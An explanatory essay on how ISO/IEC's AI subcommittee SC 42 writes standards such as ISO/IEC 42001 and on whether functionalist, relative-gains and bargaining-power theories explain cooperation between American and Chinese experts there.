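# Functionalist and epistemic-community theories of technical cooperation, applied to American and Chinese experts in AI standards committees

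## How AI standards are made and where American and Chinese experts meet

International committees write the technical standards for artificial intelligence, and American and Chinese experts sit together on the main ones. Their governments compete over the same technology. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and China is spending heavily to replace American suppliers. Can engineers from rival powers cooperate while their governments compete, and does their cooperation matter for anything beyond the standards themselves?

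Political scientists have studied such questions since the 1940s. Many distinguish high politics (security and state survival) from low politics (economic, technical and welfare matters). Agreeing on a glossary of AI terms looks like low politics, but AI as a whole has moved into high politics. This makes AI standards a harder test of cooperation than postal rates or shipping container widths.

Three theories give reasons for optimism about technical cooperation. David Mitrany, the founder of functionalism, argued that international bodies built around single practical tasks can bypass political conflict and in time reduce it. Ernst Haas revised this into neofunctionalism, in which interest groups and officials, each pursuing their own aims, carry cooperation into new areas. In a separate theory, his son Peter Haas argued that an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share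 values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim, can change what governments think they want.

American and Chinese experts might cooperate well inside a committee and still stop as soon as their governments tell them to. Or they might cooperate for decades without changing how the two governments deal with each other. The cooperation can also be explained without any of the three theories, since both sides may write a common standard simply because they gain from having one.

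### What a standard is

A technical standard is a published document of agreed definitions, requirements or methods. It is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. Some standards fix the dimensions of a plug or the format of a video file, but many AI standards are about how organisations should behave.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known example. ISO (2023) describes it as the first standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. It is open to companies, charities and public agencies of any size, whether they build AI systems or only use them. According to the final draft put to the vote (ISO/IEC, 2023), an organisation that follows the standard writes an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. It also assesses the risks of its AI systems and their likely effects on people, audits itself and corrects any problems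 it finds. The requirements apply to the organisation, so a company can conform without anyone having tested a particular model for accuracy or safety.

These voluntary documents can gain force in several ways. A customer may refuse to buy from an uncertified supplier. A regulator may cite the standard in a rule, and ISO and IEC warn readers on the cover of each final draft that this can happen. Other standards bodies may adopt the text. For example, 42001 is now also a European standard, which the Slovenian standards institute published in May 2026 (SIST, 2026). Members of the World Trade Organization have also agreed to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, with some exceptions. A country that helps write the international text may therefore be shaping rules that its exporters will face in other countries.

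### Four places to write one

AI standards come from several organisations, which differ in whom they let in and who has the last word.

| Organisation | Who takes part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC (the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission) | Experts whom national bodies and some outside organisations appoint | National bodies, with one vote per country in joint committees |
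| ITU (the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency) | Governments; companies and universities can join as paying members | Governments, where a text has policy or regulatory implications; on other texts the wider membership has more say |
| IEEE (a professional association of engineers) | Individuals or, in some projects, companies and other organisations | The people or organisations in the ballot group, at least 75 per cent of whose votes must be in favour |
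| IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force) | Anyone, as an individual | No formal vote; the chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus" |

At the IETF, engineers from Huawei and Cisco take part on the same terms, and neither represents a country. At ITU, states take part directly. ISO and IEC fall in between, since individual experts draft the standards and countries vote on them. That mixture makes their joint committee on AI the most informative of these venues for studying whether technical work can stay separate from politics.

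### SC 42, the joint committee on AI

The committee's full name is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. JTC 1 is the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for artificial intelligence. JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017. SC 42 first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, and ISO and IEC completed ratification that May. One of the Beijing resolutions added societal concerns to the programme of work, so the committee's remit has covered more than engineering from the start.

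An American, Wael William Diab, has chaired SC 42 since it was founded, and ISO lists his term as ending at the end of 2027. The committee manager, Heather Benko, comes from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which provides the secretariat. These posts carry less national power than they might seem to, because the chair has no vote and cannot serve as a national delegate in the same committee, and both chair and secretariat must act in a purely international capacity. They still control the timetable and the paperwork, and the chair judges whether members have reached consensus.

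SC 42 has grown quickly. An archived ISO page shows that it had 31 full members, 16 observers and 6 published standards in December 2020. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025) shows that by September 2025 it had 49 full members, 26 observers, more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 active projects, 17 of them new within the year. Full members must vote and contribute to meetings, while observers receive the documents and may comment. About a third of the member countries are developing countries.

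About 250 people attend a typical plenary, half of them by video. The most recent plenary took place in Singapore in April 2026. Most drafting happens between plenaries, in five working groups that cover foundations, data, trustworthiness, applications and computing methods. An American leads one of these groups and a Chinese expert leads another. Joint groups with other committees handle subjects such as health, finance and the testing of AI systems. By June 2026, ISO's page for the committee listed 25 outside organisations, including ITU and IEEE, that could appoint experts and propose projects but not vote.

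### From proposal to publication

Work on 42001 began in Tokyo in October 2019, when SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management system standard for AI. In April 2020 the committee approved a study of the case for such a standard, and that October it approved a project plan, according to the record of its meetings in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the steps such a project follows. This latest edition is the first to put both organisations under a single set of rules. SC 42 wrote 42001 under earlier editions, which had somewhat different time limits.

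A new project needs a proposal, usually from a national body. The committee's full members vote on it, normally over 12 weeks, and two-thirds of those voting must approve, which would mean 33 if all 49 members of SC 42 voted. In a committee of this size, at least five of the members in favour must also commit experts to the work, so neither China nor the United States can start a project with only its own experts. This second condition may matter more in practice.

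A working group then writes the draft. National bodies appoint most of its experts individually, and these experts act "in a personal capacity and not as the official representative" of whoever appointed them. An American engineer can therefore side with a Chinese colleague against another American without breaching any instruction that ISO or IEC recognises. But ISO and IEC also recommend that experts stay in close contact with the body that appointed them and tell it early how opinion in the group is moving, so the separation is looser than the quoted phrase suggests. The convenor, who leads the group, must set aside any national position.

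Working groups proceed by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on important points. Once the group agrees on a draft, it normally goes to every member of the committee for 8 to 16 weeks of comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair, with the committee manager, decides whether consensus exists. Members who keep objecting have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they cannot veto the draft. If the chair is unsure whether consensus exists, a two-thirds vote of the full members may be enough to advance the draft.

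According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, India's national standards body, individual registered experts develop the working draft, and member countries give their opinions on later drafts. Countries do this through national mirror committees, which are domestic panels that follow the work of an international committee.

The first formal vote on the text comes at the enquiry stage and lasts 12 weeks. All national bodies may take part, including those that have never joined the committee. For 42001 this stage fell in the winter of 2022–23, when the AI Standards Hub, a British website, carried a last call for public comments on the enquiry draft. A draft that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise the national bodies vote again on a final draft, and no technical changes are allowed at that point. The final vote on 42001 ran from 6 October to 1 December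 2023 (such votes now last six weeks), and IEC (2023) gives 18 December as the publication date.

ISO/IEC 42001 took a little over four years from the Tokyo meeting. That is slow for a field in which models change every few months, but under the current rules the ISO and IEC offices cancel any project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, unless it receives a single extension of up to a year. 42001 took almost exactly 36 months to go from project plan to final vote.

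### Why neither country can pass or stop a draft alone

To pass, the enquiry draft and the final draft each need at least two-thirds of the votes cast by full members to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against.

Suppose that 36 full members and 4 observers vote on a draft and nobody abstains. The draft passes if at least 24 full members (two-thirds of 36) approve it and no more than 10 of all the voters (a quarter of 40) vote against it.

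The second test is stricter here. If only 24 full members approve, the other 12 have voted no, which is more than the 10 votes against that the test allows. The draft therefore needs at least 26 full members in favour, and if it has exactly 26, all four observers must vote yes as well. The smallest winning total is 30 to 10. With 36 full members voting, the two-thirds test is stricter only if more than 12 observers and other countries also vote.

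The United States and China each have one of these 40 votes. Either would need 29 other votes to pass a draft and ten others to block one. If both voted no, they would still need nine more votes to block it.

Two counting rules affect how a government could use its country's vote. Abstentions are excluded from both tests, so a text becomes easier to block as more members abstain. If 10 of the 40 abstained, eight "no" votes would be enough. A "no" vote also counts only if it comes with technical comments. When a national body's reasons are not clearly technical, the committee manager must contact that body within two weeks, and a dispute can go to the management boards of ISO and IEC. A national body that wants to vote no because of a trade war must therefore find a technical objection to the text. A competent delegation can do this without much difficulty, so the rule limits political language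 in the ballot more than it limits politically motivated votes.

### Who casts the votes

Different kinds of organisation cast the American and Chinese votes. ANSI, which casts the American vote, is a private non-profit that accredits the organisations that write American standards but writes none itself. A committee of one of these organisations, INCITS, develops the American position on SC 42 drafts. The committee's members include technology companies, universities and federal agencies. An agency can argue for its view there, but the federal government has no formal authority over ANSI's vote.

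The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is a state body. Since 2018 it has been part of the State Administration for Market Regulation, which still uses the SAC name in its dealings abroad. In November 2026 an official of the regulator said openly that it had organised leading companies and research institutes to head work on 29 basic AI standards in ISO and IEC, according to the journalist 付 (2026) in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, provides much of the technical support for China's part in SC 42.

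Companies send people to INCITS because they have products to sell, and Chinese companies have commercial reasons of their own for joining SC 42, so this is not a contrast between disinterested Americans and directed Chinese. But the rule on personal capacity applies in the same words to people in very different positions, such as an engineer employed by an American software company and a researcher whose institute answers to a Chinese ministry.

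## Mitrany's functionalism: separating technical work from politics

David Mitrany thought that differences like those between American and Chinese experts would matter less once people had a practical job to do together. He made the case for functionalism in *A Working Peace System*, a pamphlet published in London in 1943.

Mitrany (1888–1975) came from Romania, where the law barred Jews like him from politics and landowning. He moved to London in 1912 and spent much of the 1930s in the United States. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013) describes how he returned to London when war broke out and joined a Foreign Office study group, while many British intellectuals were drawing up plans for the postwar world. The pamphlet was one such plan. "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety," Mitrany wrote in *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (1948).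 He was urging governments to act, so testing his ideas on AI committees requires first turning his programme into predictions.

### From one shared task to many

Mitrany's argument starts with needs that cross borders. A letter from Paris to Tokyo depends on more than one country's postal system, and Mitrany thought that more and more of ordinary life had become like this. According to Ashworth's *David Mitrany and South-East Europe* (2005), he believed that society was now global, so a security system built on separate states threatened the social life it existed to protect.

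Mitrany argued that governments should set up an international body for a single technical need and give it no other task. The Universal Postal Union and the other public unions of the nineteenth century were precedents. Members of a postal union give up some control over one activity, but they do not have to agree about borders, forms of government or who started the last war. Mitrany expected governments to accept this limited loss of control far more readily than a treaty that surrendered sovereignty in general.

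Mitrany called the next step technical self-determination, meaning that the task determines what powers the body needs, who should belong to it and how large an area it should cover. Railways need coordination within a continent, shipping between continents and aviation across the world, so their authorities should cover areas of different sizes. On this logic, a landlocked country has little claim to help run a shipping authority, however powerful the country is. If the task changes, the members can change the body without amending a constitution.

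Mitrany's working model was the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created the agency in 1933 to control floods and generate power in a river basin that extends into seven states, and the basin's boundaries determined where it worked. Mitrany admired Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal for taking up problems one at a time. He thought it had transformed American government without changing the text of the Constitution.

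In Mitrany's theory, a body that delivers the mail or prevents floods wins support from the people who benefit, and they become less nationalistic. As such bodies multiply, they form a network across national frontiers. The frontiers stay in place but matter less and less, and in this sense Mitrany hoped to "make frontiers meaningless". Related bodies could coordinate where necessary, and he saw no need for a political authority above them all. Another benefit Ashworth lists is that governments without control of essential functions would find it harder to mobilise their economies for total war.

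Mitrany thought people other than diplomats could do this work. According to Rosenboim, he regarded private business as a source of tested models for cooperation across borders, and in 1943 he became an adviser to Unilever, the Anglo-Dutch consumer goods company. It is therefore reasonable to apply his ideas to ISO and IEC, even though private organisations such as ANSI are among their members.

SC 42 only partly fits Mitrany's argument. It deals with one technology and takes members from any political camp, as a functional body should. But it has no authority to carry anything out, and each national body has one vote whatever its country's stake in AI. It is also unlikely to win popular support, since hardly anyone outside the field has heard of ISO/IEC 42001. Any loyalty it wins will probably come from the companies and engineers who use its standards.

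### Why Mitrany rejected federation

Many of Mitrany's contemporaries wanted states to merge into larger unions. In 1939, for example, the American journalist Clarence Streit proposed a federation of the North Atlantic democracies. Mitrany thought a federation would be hard to set up, because its members would first have to agree on a constitution and a division of powers. Even if they succeeded, he thought, they would only have built a bigger state with its own frontier, army and outsiders to fear, so the old security problem would return on a larger scale.

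Streit's plan also made a form of government the test for membership, so it would have left out the Soviet Union, on whose army the Allies depended by the time Mitrany wrote. A functional body requires only a shared need, so governments that distrust each other can join. Nobody expects the United States and China to federate, but both have companies that need to describe, test and sell AI systems.

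### Engineers with the same hope

Some of the engineers who wrote the first international standards had a similar hope decades before Mitrany's pamphlet. Yates and Murphy (2007) tell their story in *Coordinating International Standards*, using the minutes of the early standards bodies. Thirty-three delegates from 13 countries met in London in 1906 to found the IEC, whose design was close to what Mitrany would later recommend. Its one job was to standardise the names and ratings of electrical machinery. Each country had a vote, but its technical societies normally chose who represented it, and the government did so only where no such society existed.

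Charles Le Maistre, the IEC's first general secretary, visited New York in August 1919, weeks after the Treaty of Versailles was signed. He told the American standards committee that bringing together the engineers of the English-speaking countries would soon be "one of the greatest helps towards the peace of the world". Yates told MIT Sloan that by the 1920s people in the standards movement thought of themselves as pivotal to world peace. *Voluntary Standard Setting* (2015), an essay on the movement's history, includes war between rival industrial powers among the problems that the standardizers expected their work to help solve.

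Others wanted the same standards for different reasons. Comfort Adams, the Harvard professor who chaired the American committee, thanked Le Maistre for his speech and returned to his own theme, labour productivity. Earlier that year he had warned that the United States must raise productivity or face the possibility of "a Bolshevik movement". Herbert Hoover, then Commerce Secretary, told the committee in 1922 that standards would protect American exports. Engineers' presence on a standards committee is therefore weak evidence that they expect anything from it beyond a good standard.

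When she and Murphy published a longer history of the standardization movement, Yates told MIT News, "Standardization didn't create world peace, but it has been good for the world."

### Can anyone keep technical questions apart from political ones?

Mitrany's plan requires states to treat some problems as technical and keep their quarrels out of them. Inis Claude, an American scholar of international organisation, doubted that they could. He made this argument in *Swords into Plowshares*, a 1950s textbook that became a standard reference in debates about functionalism. A later French rereading of Mitrany, *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, argues that he put too much faith in common needs and ended up implying that experts could settle political conflicts by discussing them.

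An example from the early standards movement supports Claude's view. In 1919 the International Aircraft Standards Commission asked the American committee to set up a national counterpart. The committee replied that Congress would have to take up the matter first. It gave this answer in no other field that it discussed. Yates and Murphy suggest that the commission's origins in a Franco-German arrangement may have been part of the reason. Aircraft had also just become weapons. Standardizing a bolt becomes more than a technical matter when the bolt goes into a warplane, and AI has the same difficulty, since similar software may sort customer complaints or military images.

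One reply is that members can design the separation, and that it can be partial. They can agree to treat a subject as technical without believing that it is technical by nature, and they can write rules that help, such as the ISO and IEC rule that a "no" vote counts only if it comes with technical comments. They can also leave out topics that would break up the group. When delegates met in New York in 1945 to plan what became ISO, a Chinese representative suggested using a single system of measurement wherever possible. Percy Good, the lead British delegate, said that Britain would take no part in any discussion of the issue, and the delegates still went on to found ISO.

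This reply seems right, but a body that survives by avoiding divisive subjects may contribute little on the ones that matter most. AI experts could agree on vocabulary and management systems for years while leaving surveillance and weapons to others. The committee would then be well insulated from the rivalry but have little influence over it.

AI poses a further problem for Mitrany's functionalism. His examples are tasks with a visible result, such as delivering a letter. The task is much less obvious when a committee defines trustworthiness or decides which effects of AI on society a company should assess. Ernst Haas's neofunctionalism does not depend on keeping technical work free of politics.

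### Does peace have to come first?

Claude also questioned whether practical cooperation would produce peace, as Mitrany hoped, since states may cooperate on practical matters only when they are already at peace, or at least not expecting war.

The Second World War is the clearest test in the history of standards. The International Federation of the National Standardizing Associations (ISA), a forerunner of ISO founded in 1926, tried to continue its work after the fighting began. In 1940 one of its committees approved "nano-" as the prefix for a billionth, but by early 1941 ISA had stopped work and left its files in neutral Switzerland. The IEC went into what its members called hibernation.

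The Allies still needed common standards. *The Economist* estimated that the difference between British and American screw threads cost them at least £25 million. In 1944 they set up their own standards committee, which excluded enemy, occupied and neutral countries. When the war ended, a member of the American association's council asked why they did not simply revive ISA, and the chairman answered that enemy countries had belonged to it.

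Alliance rather than need therefore determined who worked together. This is a serious failure for functionalism, though it happened under extreme conditions and did not last. By April 1947, the first 15 countries whose standards bodies had ratified ISO's constitution included Finland, which had fought alongside Germany, and neutral Sweden and Switzerland. The Soviet Union joined ISO while staying out of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and in 1954 ISO made a concession across the Cold War divide by giving Russian equal standing with English and French.

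Mitrany's best defence is that cooperation never has to start from nothing. Yates and Murphy find that each new standards body took over procedures from the one before, and that people such as Le Maistre served in several of them. The technical committee, for instance, went from the IEC to ISA and then to ISO. Cooperation needed peace to resume, but it resumed faster because earlier engineers had left procedures to build on. The United States and China are not at war, so cooperation between their experts is a much easier case for the theory than cooperation in 1941, but a harder one than postal cooperation in peacetime.

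### Who loses, and who has a say

Experts cannot always settle a technical question by finding one best answer, because a standard can benefit some companies more than others. One company's product may already comply with a draft standard while a competitor has to redesign its own. Britain refused to discuss units of measurement because its industry used inches and would have had to pay for a change, not because of military rivalry. States may therefore want a common standard but have to bargain over which one to adopt.

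In *Engineers as Visionaries?*, a review of Yates and Murphy's longer history, the political scientist Tim Büthe questions their suggestion that consensus standard setting follows a very different logic from commerce or politics. He has asked engineering colleagues at the Technical University of Munich about it, a sample he admits is unscientific. About half see standards mainly as a constraint and want nothing to do with writing them. The others value standards, and several have sat on committees. They say young engineers often arrive expecting to work out the best technical solution, then leave in frustration when they discover how much commercial interests, coalitions and personalities matter.

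Büthe thinks the engineers' history shows that genuine cooperation is possible despite strong commercial interests, as long as participants believe to some extent that a public interest exists and are willing to work for it. He does not conclude that the engineers' ideals are a pretence. His claim about cooperation is more modest than Mitrany's and easier to defend. It also makes the outcome depend on who takes part, which Mitrany tended to play down because he emphasised the task.

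Another long-standing complaint is that functional bodies give power to unelected experts. Theiler (2022), in *International functionalism and democracy*, partly agrees. Mitrany made no provision for democracy inside his agencies because he assumed that experts could identify, rank and meet needs without controversy. Theiler calls this assumption naive, since people will always disagree about which needs should come first.

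But Theiler argues that Mitrany did not need the assumption. Functionalism's core claim is that institutions work best when their form and authority follow from their function, which does not require experts to have the last word. A functional body could hold votes and expect arguments. Critics answer that the people such a body serves have too little in common to sustain a democracy. Theiler draws on several strands of democratic theory to reply that people without a strong shared identity can still commit to meeting shared needs democratically.

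ISO and IEC already have votes, appeals and public comment periods, so they are less technocratic than the agencies Mitrany imagined. Their weakness is in who participates. Büthe's colleagues worry that civil society groups are mostly absent while experts write a standard and can object only after it is written. This could matter a lot for AI standards, which often concern effects on people who will never see the draft.

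### Does taking part change people?

Part of Mitrany's argument is psychological. If people who work together across borders come to see each other differently, the effects may outlast any single project. By the early 1970s there was enough research on participants in international organisations to check whether this happens.

Wolf (1973), in *International Organization and Attitude Change*, used social psychology to spell out how membership of an international organisation might change someone's outlook, mainly through socialisation, the process by which people take on the attitudes of a group they join. He then assessed how far existing studies of participants in various organisations supported this idea, but did not run a survey of his own.

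The support was partial. Socialisation moved attitudes some way towards what Wolf calls an "internationalist outlook", but conflict inside the organisation also significantly influenced whether and how they changed. Wolf concluded that functionalists had not adequately accounted for this conflict or said enough about how socialisation works. He suggested that they also consider how organisations differ in social structure.

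These findings fit standards work fairly well, because writing a standard is largely arguing. Two experts who spend four years on a definition may become friends, or each may decide that the other is there to stall, and we cannot predict which from contact alone.

An internationalist outlook is also different from trust in a rival. An American expert could become devoted to ISO and remain suspicious of the Chinese delegation, or could trust one Chinese colleague and nobody else from China. People who volunteer for international committees may have been unusually open to foreigners before they joined, so a survey of current members could find plenty of goodwill that the committee did not create.

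### What functionalism predicts for AI committees

Mitrany wrote nothing about AI, but three predictions follow from his argument without much strain.

Functionalism predicts that the task, rather than political alliance, decides who works together. National bodies would send experts to the projects that matter to their industries, whoever proposed them. SC 42 is a good place to test this because no country can start a project there with only its own experts. If the prediction is correct, Chinese proposals should attract experts from American allies with an interest in the subject, and American proposals should attract Chinese experts. The prediction would be wrong if support regularly followed political alignment even when that conflicted with industrial interests, or if the two camps took their work to separate organisations. However, allies often have similar industries, so what looks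 like a political bloc may only be a group of countries with the same needs.

**Work continues when relations worsen.** If Mitrany is right, members will keep attending, proposing projects and deciding on technical grounds after a crisis between their governments. One test is to compare the committee's record before and after a dated shock, such as the American chip restrictions of 2022. Withdrawn experts, stalled joint projects or a run of "no" votes with thin technical comments would count against the prediction if they followed the crisis and had no better explanation. Continued work would be weaker evidence in its favour, because two governments that both wanted a standard would probably let their experts carry on even if Mitrany were wrong.

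**Participants come to trust one another more.** American and Chinese experts who have worked together for several years should be more willing than newcomers to share information, accept the other side's account of its motives and believe that it will keep to a compromise. The prediction would fail if trust did not rise with experience. A higher average would not support it either if trust rose only because less trusting members had left.

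Researchers have hardly measured trust in AI committees. Attendance, votes and project lists are recorded, but they don't show what participants think of each other, and people can cooperate for years without much trust if the rules protect them. For a proper test, researchers would ask experts the same questions when they join and again some years later, and compare their answers with those of similar engineers who never took part.

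## Shared interest and bargaining power as rival explanations

American and Chinese experts may cooperate simply because both sides gain from a common standard. A Chinese company that sells software abroad saves money if customers in Brazil and Germany ask for the same documents, and so does its American competitor. This explanation works even if the political rivalry does not change. Because it assumes less than functionalism, it should be preferred when the evidence fits both.

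### A game with two good outcomes

Suppose the United States and China must each choose one of two drafts to support. American companies have already built products around one draft, and Chinese companies around the other. In each cell below, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff.

| | China backs the American-favoured draft | China backs the Chinese-favoured draft |
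|---|---|---|
| **US backs the American-favoured draft** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **US backs the Chinese-favoured draft** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

In the game theorists' Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. *Setting International Standards*, by the political scientists Mattli and Büthe (2003), uses the game as a simple model of standard setting. Both sides prefer either common standard to none and disagree only over which one to adopt, so their conflict is distributional.

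Either agreement is stable once the two countries reach it. If both have adopted the American-favoured standard, China would reduce its payoff from 2 to 1 by abandoning it unilaterally, so the agreement holds without trust or policing. In the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so cooperation requires trust or a credible threat.

The two sides do need to talk. If each has to guess what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each backs its own draft three times out of four. Their choices then match only three times out of eight, and each side averages 1.75, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's draft. A committee is therefore useful even to members who care only about their own sales. It also lets them take turns, using the American draft on one subject and the Chinese draft on the next, for an average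 of 3 each.

Shared interest does not guarantee a standard, however. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, give the example of electrical plugs, which differ even among countries with the same household voltage. A common design would help trade and make some countries' sockets safer, but it would also require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new outlets throughout many countries. In the game's terms, these switching costs have made the payoff from a common standard lower than the payoff from having none.

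Bargaining over shipping containers was more successful. *The Politics of International Standardization* (Bjørkholt, 2025), a doctoral thesis on ISO, recounts that the original container companies used boxes 24 and 35 feet long. ISO's committee approved lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, so those companies all faced heavy conversion costs. The committee chose the American design for the corner fittings after hard disputes over patents.

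Many AI standards probably involve smaller gaps than this. A company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 has to write policies and keep records, but does not have to scrap a fleet of containers. The gaps could be wider for a data format or a test that one country's products already pass.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

We have so far assumed that each country cares only about its own payoff. Realists think this assumption is a mistake. They hold that states must look after their own survival because no government stands above them. Kenneth Waltz, a realist, wrote that insecure states ask "Who will gain more?", because a rival may use its larger share to harm them.

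Joseph Grieco turned this into a formula. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that a state's utility depends on its own payoff and on the gap between that payoff and its partner's:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is the rival's, and k is the weight the state gives to the gap between them. Grieco compared k to a term in Lewis Richardson's arms-race model for how strongly a state feels it must match its rival's weapons.

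The payoffs must now stand for amounts. Mattli and Büthe use the numbers 1 to 4 only to rank outcomes, so subtracting one from another would be meaningless.

Under the American-favoured standard, China's utility is 2 − k(4 − 2), or 2 − 2k. With no common standard there is no gap, so its utility is 1. China therefore prefers the common standard only if 2 − 2k is greater than 1, that is, if k is below 1/2. Above that, China rejects the standard, even though this halves its own payoff. The United States would do the same under the Chinese-favoured standard.

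An even split of 3, 3 is worth 3 to both sides whatever the value of k.

| k | Disadvantaged side, lopsided standard | Advantaged side, lopsided standard | Either side, even split | Either side, no common standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The last column matters because Grieco left it out. In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) objects that Grieco assumes a state will refuse any deal that gives its partner more, regardless of what the state would have without the deal. A state facing destruction will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. In the standards game, checking only whether China's utility is above zero would imply that China accepts the American-favoured standard until k reaches 1, when the correct threshold is 0.5.

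The payoffs without a common standard may also be unequal. Suppose the United States would get 2 and China still 1, perhaps because foreign buyers already use American products. China's utility from refusing is then 1 − k, and it accepts the American-favoured standard as long as k is below 1. It accepts the unequal deal at higher values of k than before because refusing would also leave it behind.

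The two countries may also weigh the gap differently. If k is 0.7 for China and 0.3 for the United States, and the fallback is worth 1 to each, only the Chinese-favoured standard is acceptable to both. A government can therefore gain bargaining power if its rival knows that it resents the rival's gains.

High values of k narrow the range of possible deals, but some deals remain possible. If negotiators can divide the 6 points however they like, the disadvantaged side needs at least 2 when k is 1/2, about 2.3 when k is 1 and 2.6 when k is 2. Side-payments can make up the difference. Grieco notes that Sweden helped draw Norway towards a proposed Nordic economic union by offering most of the money for a development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry. On a standards committee, a side-payment might be a convenor's post or support for the other side's next proposal.

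### What makes the gap matter more

Grieco thought k was always above zero, meaning that even allies worry about relative gains. Some of the scholars he criticised expected this worry only in special cases. For Charles Lipson, these were security relationships. For Robert Keohane, they were competitions for things like status, which one state can have only if another does not.

AI can raise k on both counts. If a standard for testing image recognition also helps a country build targeting systems, its rival has a military reason to care who benefits more. Talk of an AI race has a similar effect even when a standard has no military use, because only one country can come first. The value of k should therefore vary within a single committee. It should be low for a glossary, which gives no country much of a lead, and might be higher for a standard that improves the performance of military systems.

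Lieshout argues that states become more sensitive to gaps in gains when they are close in power and cannot predict each other's behaviour. This describes the United States and China fairly well. But he also thinks that successful cooperation can reduce this sensitivity, k, because states that have specialised and sunk money into an arrangement become more concerned with their own returns. If he is right, self-interest alone could produce some of the tolerance that Mitrany hoped for.

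The number of states may matter too. In an exchange with Grieco and Powell, Duncan Snidal defended the result that relative gains matter less as more states take part. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that did not depend on those assumptions. In a committee as large as SC 42, an American company that rejected a standard to hold back a Chinese competitor could lose ground to Japanese and German ones. That risk would be a weak restraint, though, if the American government cared only about its position relative to China.

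### Krasner on who gets the standard it wants

Relative gains help explain why a deal fails, but they explain less about which deal wins when several are possible. Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that power determines which one wins.

Krasner framed the problem with the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the standards game, (4, 2) and (2, 4) are on the frontier, and so is (3, 3) if the sides can split the difference. (1, 1) is not, since both could do better. Krasner argued that states in global communications mostly fought over which point on the frontier to choose.

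He compared four areas. In two of them, radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), power was unevenly distributed and states disagreed about basic principles. They formed no international regime (a shared set of principles and rules) in either area. The stronger side had little need for one because a country with a satellite can photograph another without its help.

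No state could allocate radio frequencies or run international telecommunications alone, because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other and an international call needs a working network at both ends. States did create regimes in these two areas, but they changed the principles and rules as national power shifted. So power mattered in all four areas, but they differed in whether the stronger side could do without an agreement.

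AI standards could fall on either side of this line. A shared vocabulary is useful only if other countries use it, but a country with a large home market could write its own safety tests and accept that they differ from those used elsewhere. Krasner, however, studied areas in which governments were directly involved, while in committees such as SC 42, companies and private standards bodies act as intermediaries between a government and the text.

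### Mattli and Büthe's test of expertise against power

Mattli and Büthe applied the argument to ISO and IEC. One view they tested, which they call technological rationality, comes from the sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli. Loya and Boli argued in 1999 that engineers in these bodies look for the objectively best solution, and that neither rivalry between states nor the interests of individual companies affects the process. This is close to Mitrany's belief that the task itself can guide experts. If Loya and Boli are right, companies from different countries should have much the same experience of international standards.

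The competing view was that state power decides outcomes. Since the United States and Europe had roughly equal economic and political strength, this view also implied that their companies should do about equally well.

Mattli and Büthe proposed a third explanation, institutional complementarity, which is the fit between a country's domestic standards system and the international one. ISO and IEC fix the scope of a standard early and try to accommodate each national body's position. Companies therefore benefit from a domestic system that tells them about new projects quickly and helps them agree on a single position. European countries usually have one national body, organised in layers much like ISO. The United States has hundreds of standards organisations, which compete with each other and share news of international work mainly with their own members.

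To test this, they surveyed companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain between September 2001 and May 2002. The companies made chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. About 32 per cent replied, giving 1,385 responses.

| | American companies | European companies |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that standards should be developed "first and foremost" internationally | 52% | 93% |
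| Typically hear of a new international standard at the planning stage | Under 7% | Over 11% |
| Know of it by the public enquiry | Under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national standards body to get involved for them | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Often ask the Commerce Department or its European equivalent to act | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Neither of the older views predicts this pattern. Initial proposals also differed from American companies' existing practice more often than from European companies' practice. Most companies on both sides said early involvement was important when they succeeded in changing a draft. After controlling for exports, switching costs and other factors, Büthe and Mattli found that a European company was 11.5 percentage points less likely than an American one to be rarely or never involved. Company size made no difference with these controls.

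Their 2011 book, *The New Global Rulers*, extended the comparison to the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes financial reporting rules. They surveyed more than 2,000 companies and conducted over 200 interviews. As they report in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, published in The Regulatory Review, they found that American interests tend to prevail in financial rules and European interests in product standards. In each field, the side that prevailed had domestic institutions that spread information early and formed a single position. This is strong evidence for their theory, because overall state power cannot easily explain why a different side prevails in each field.

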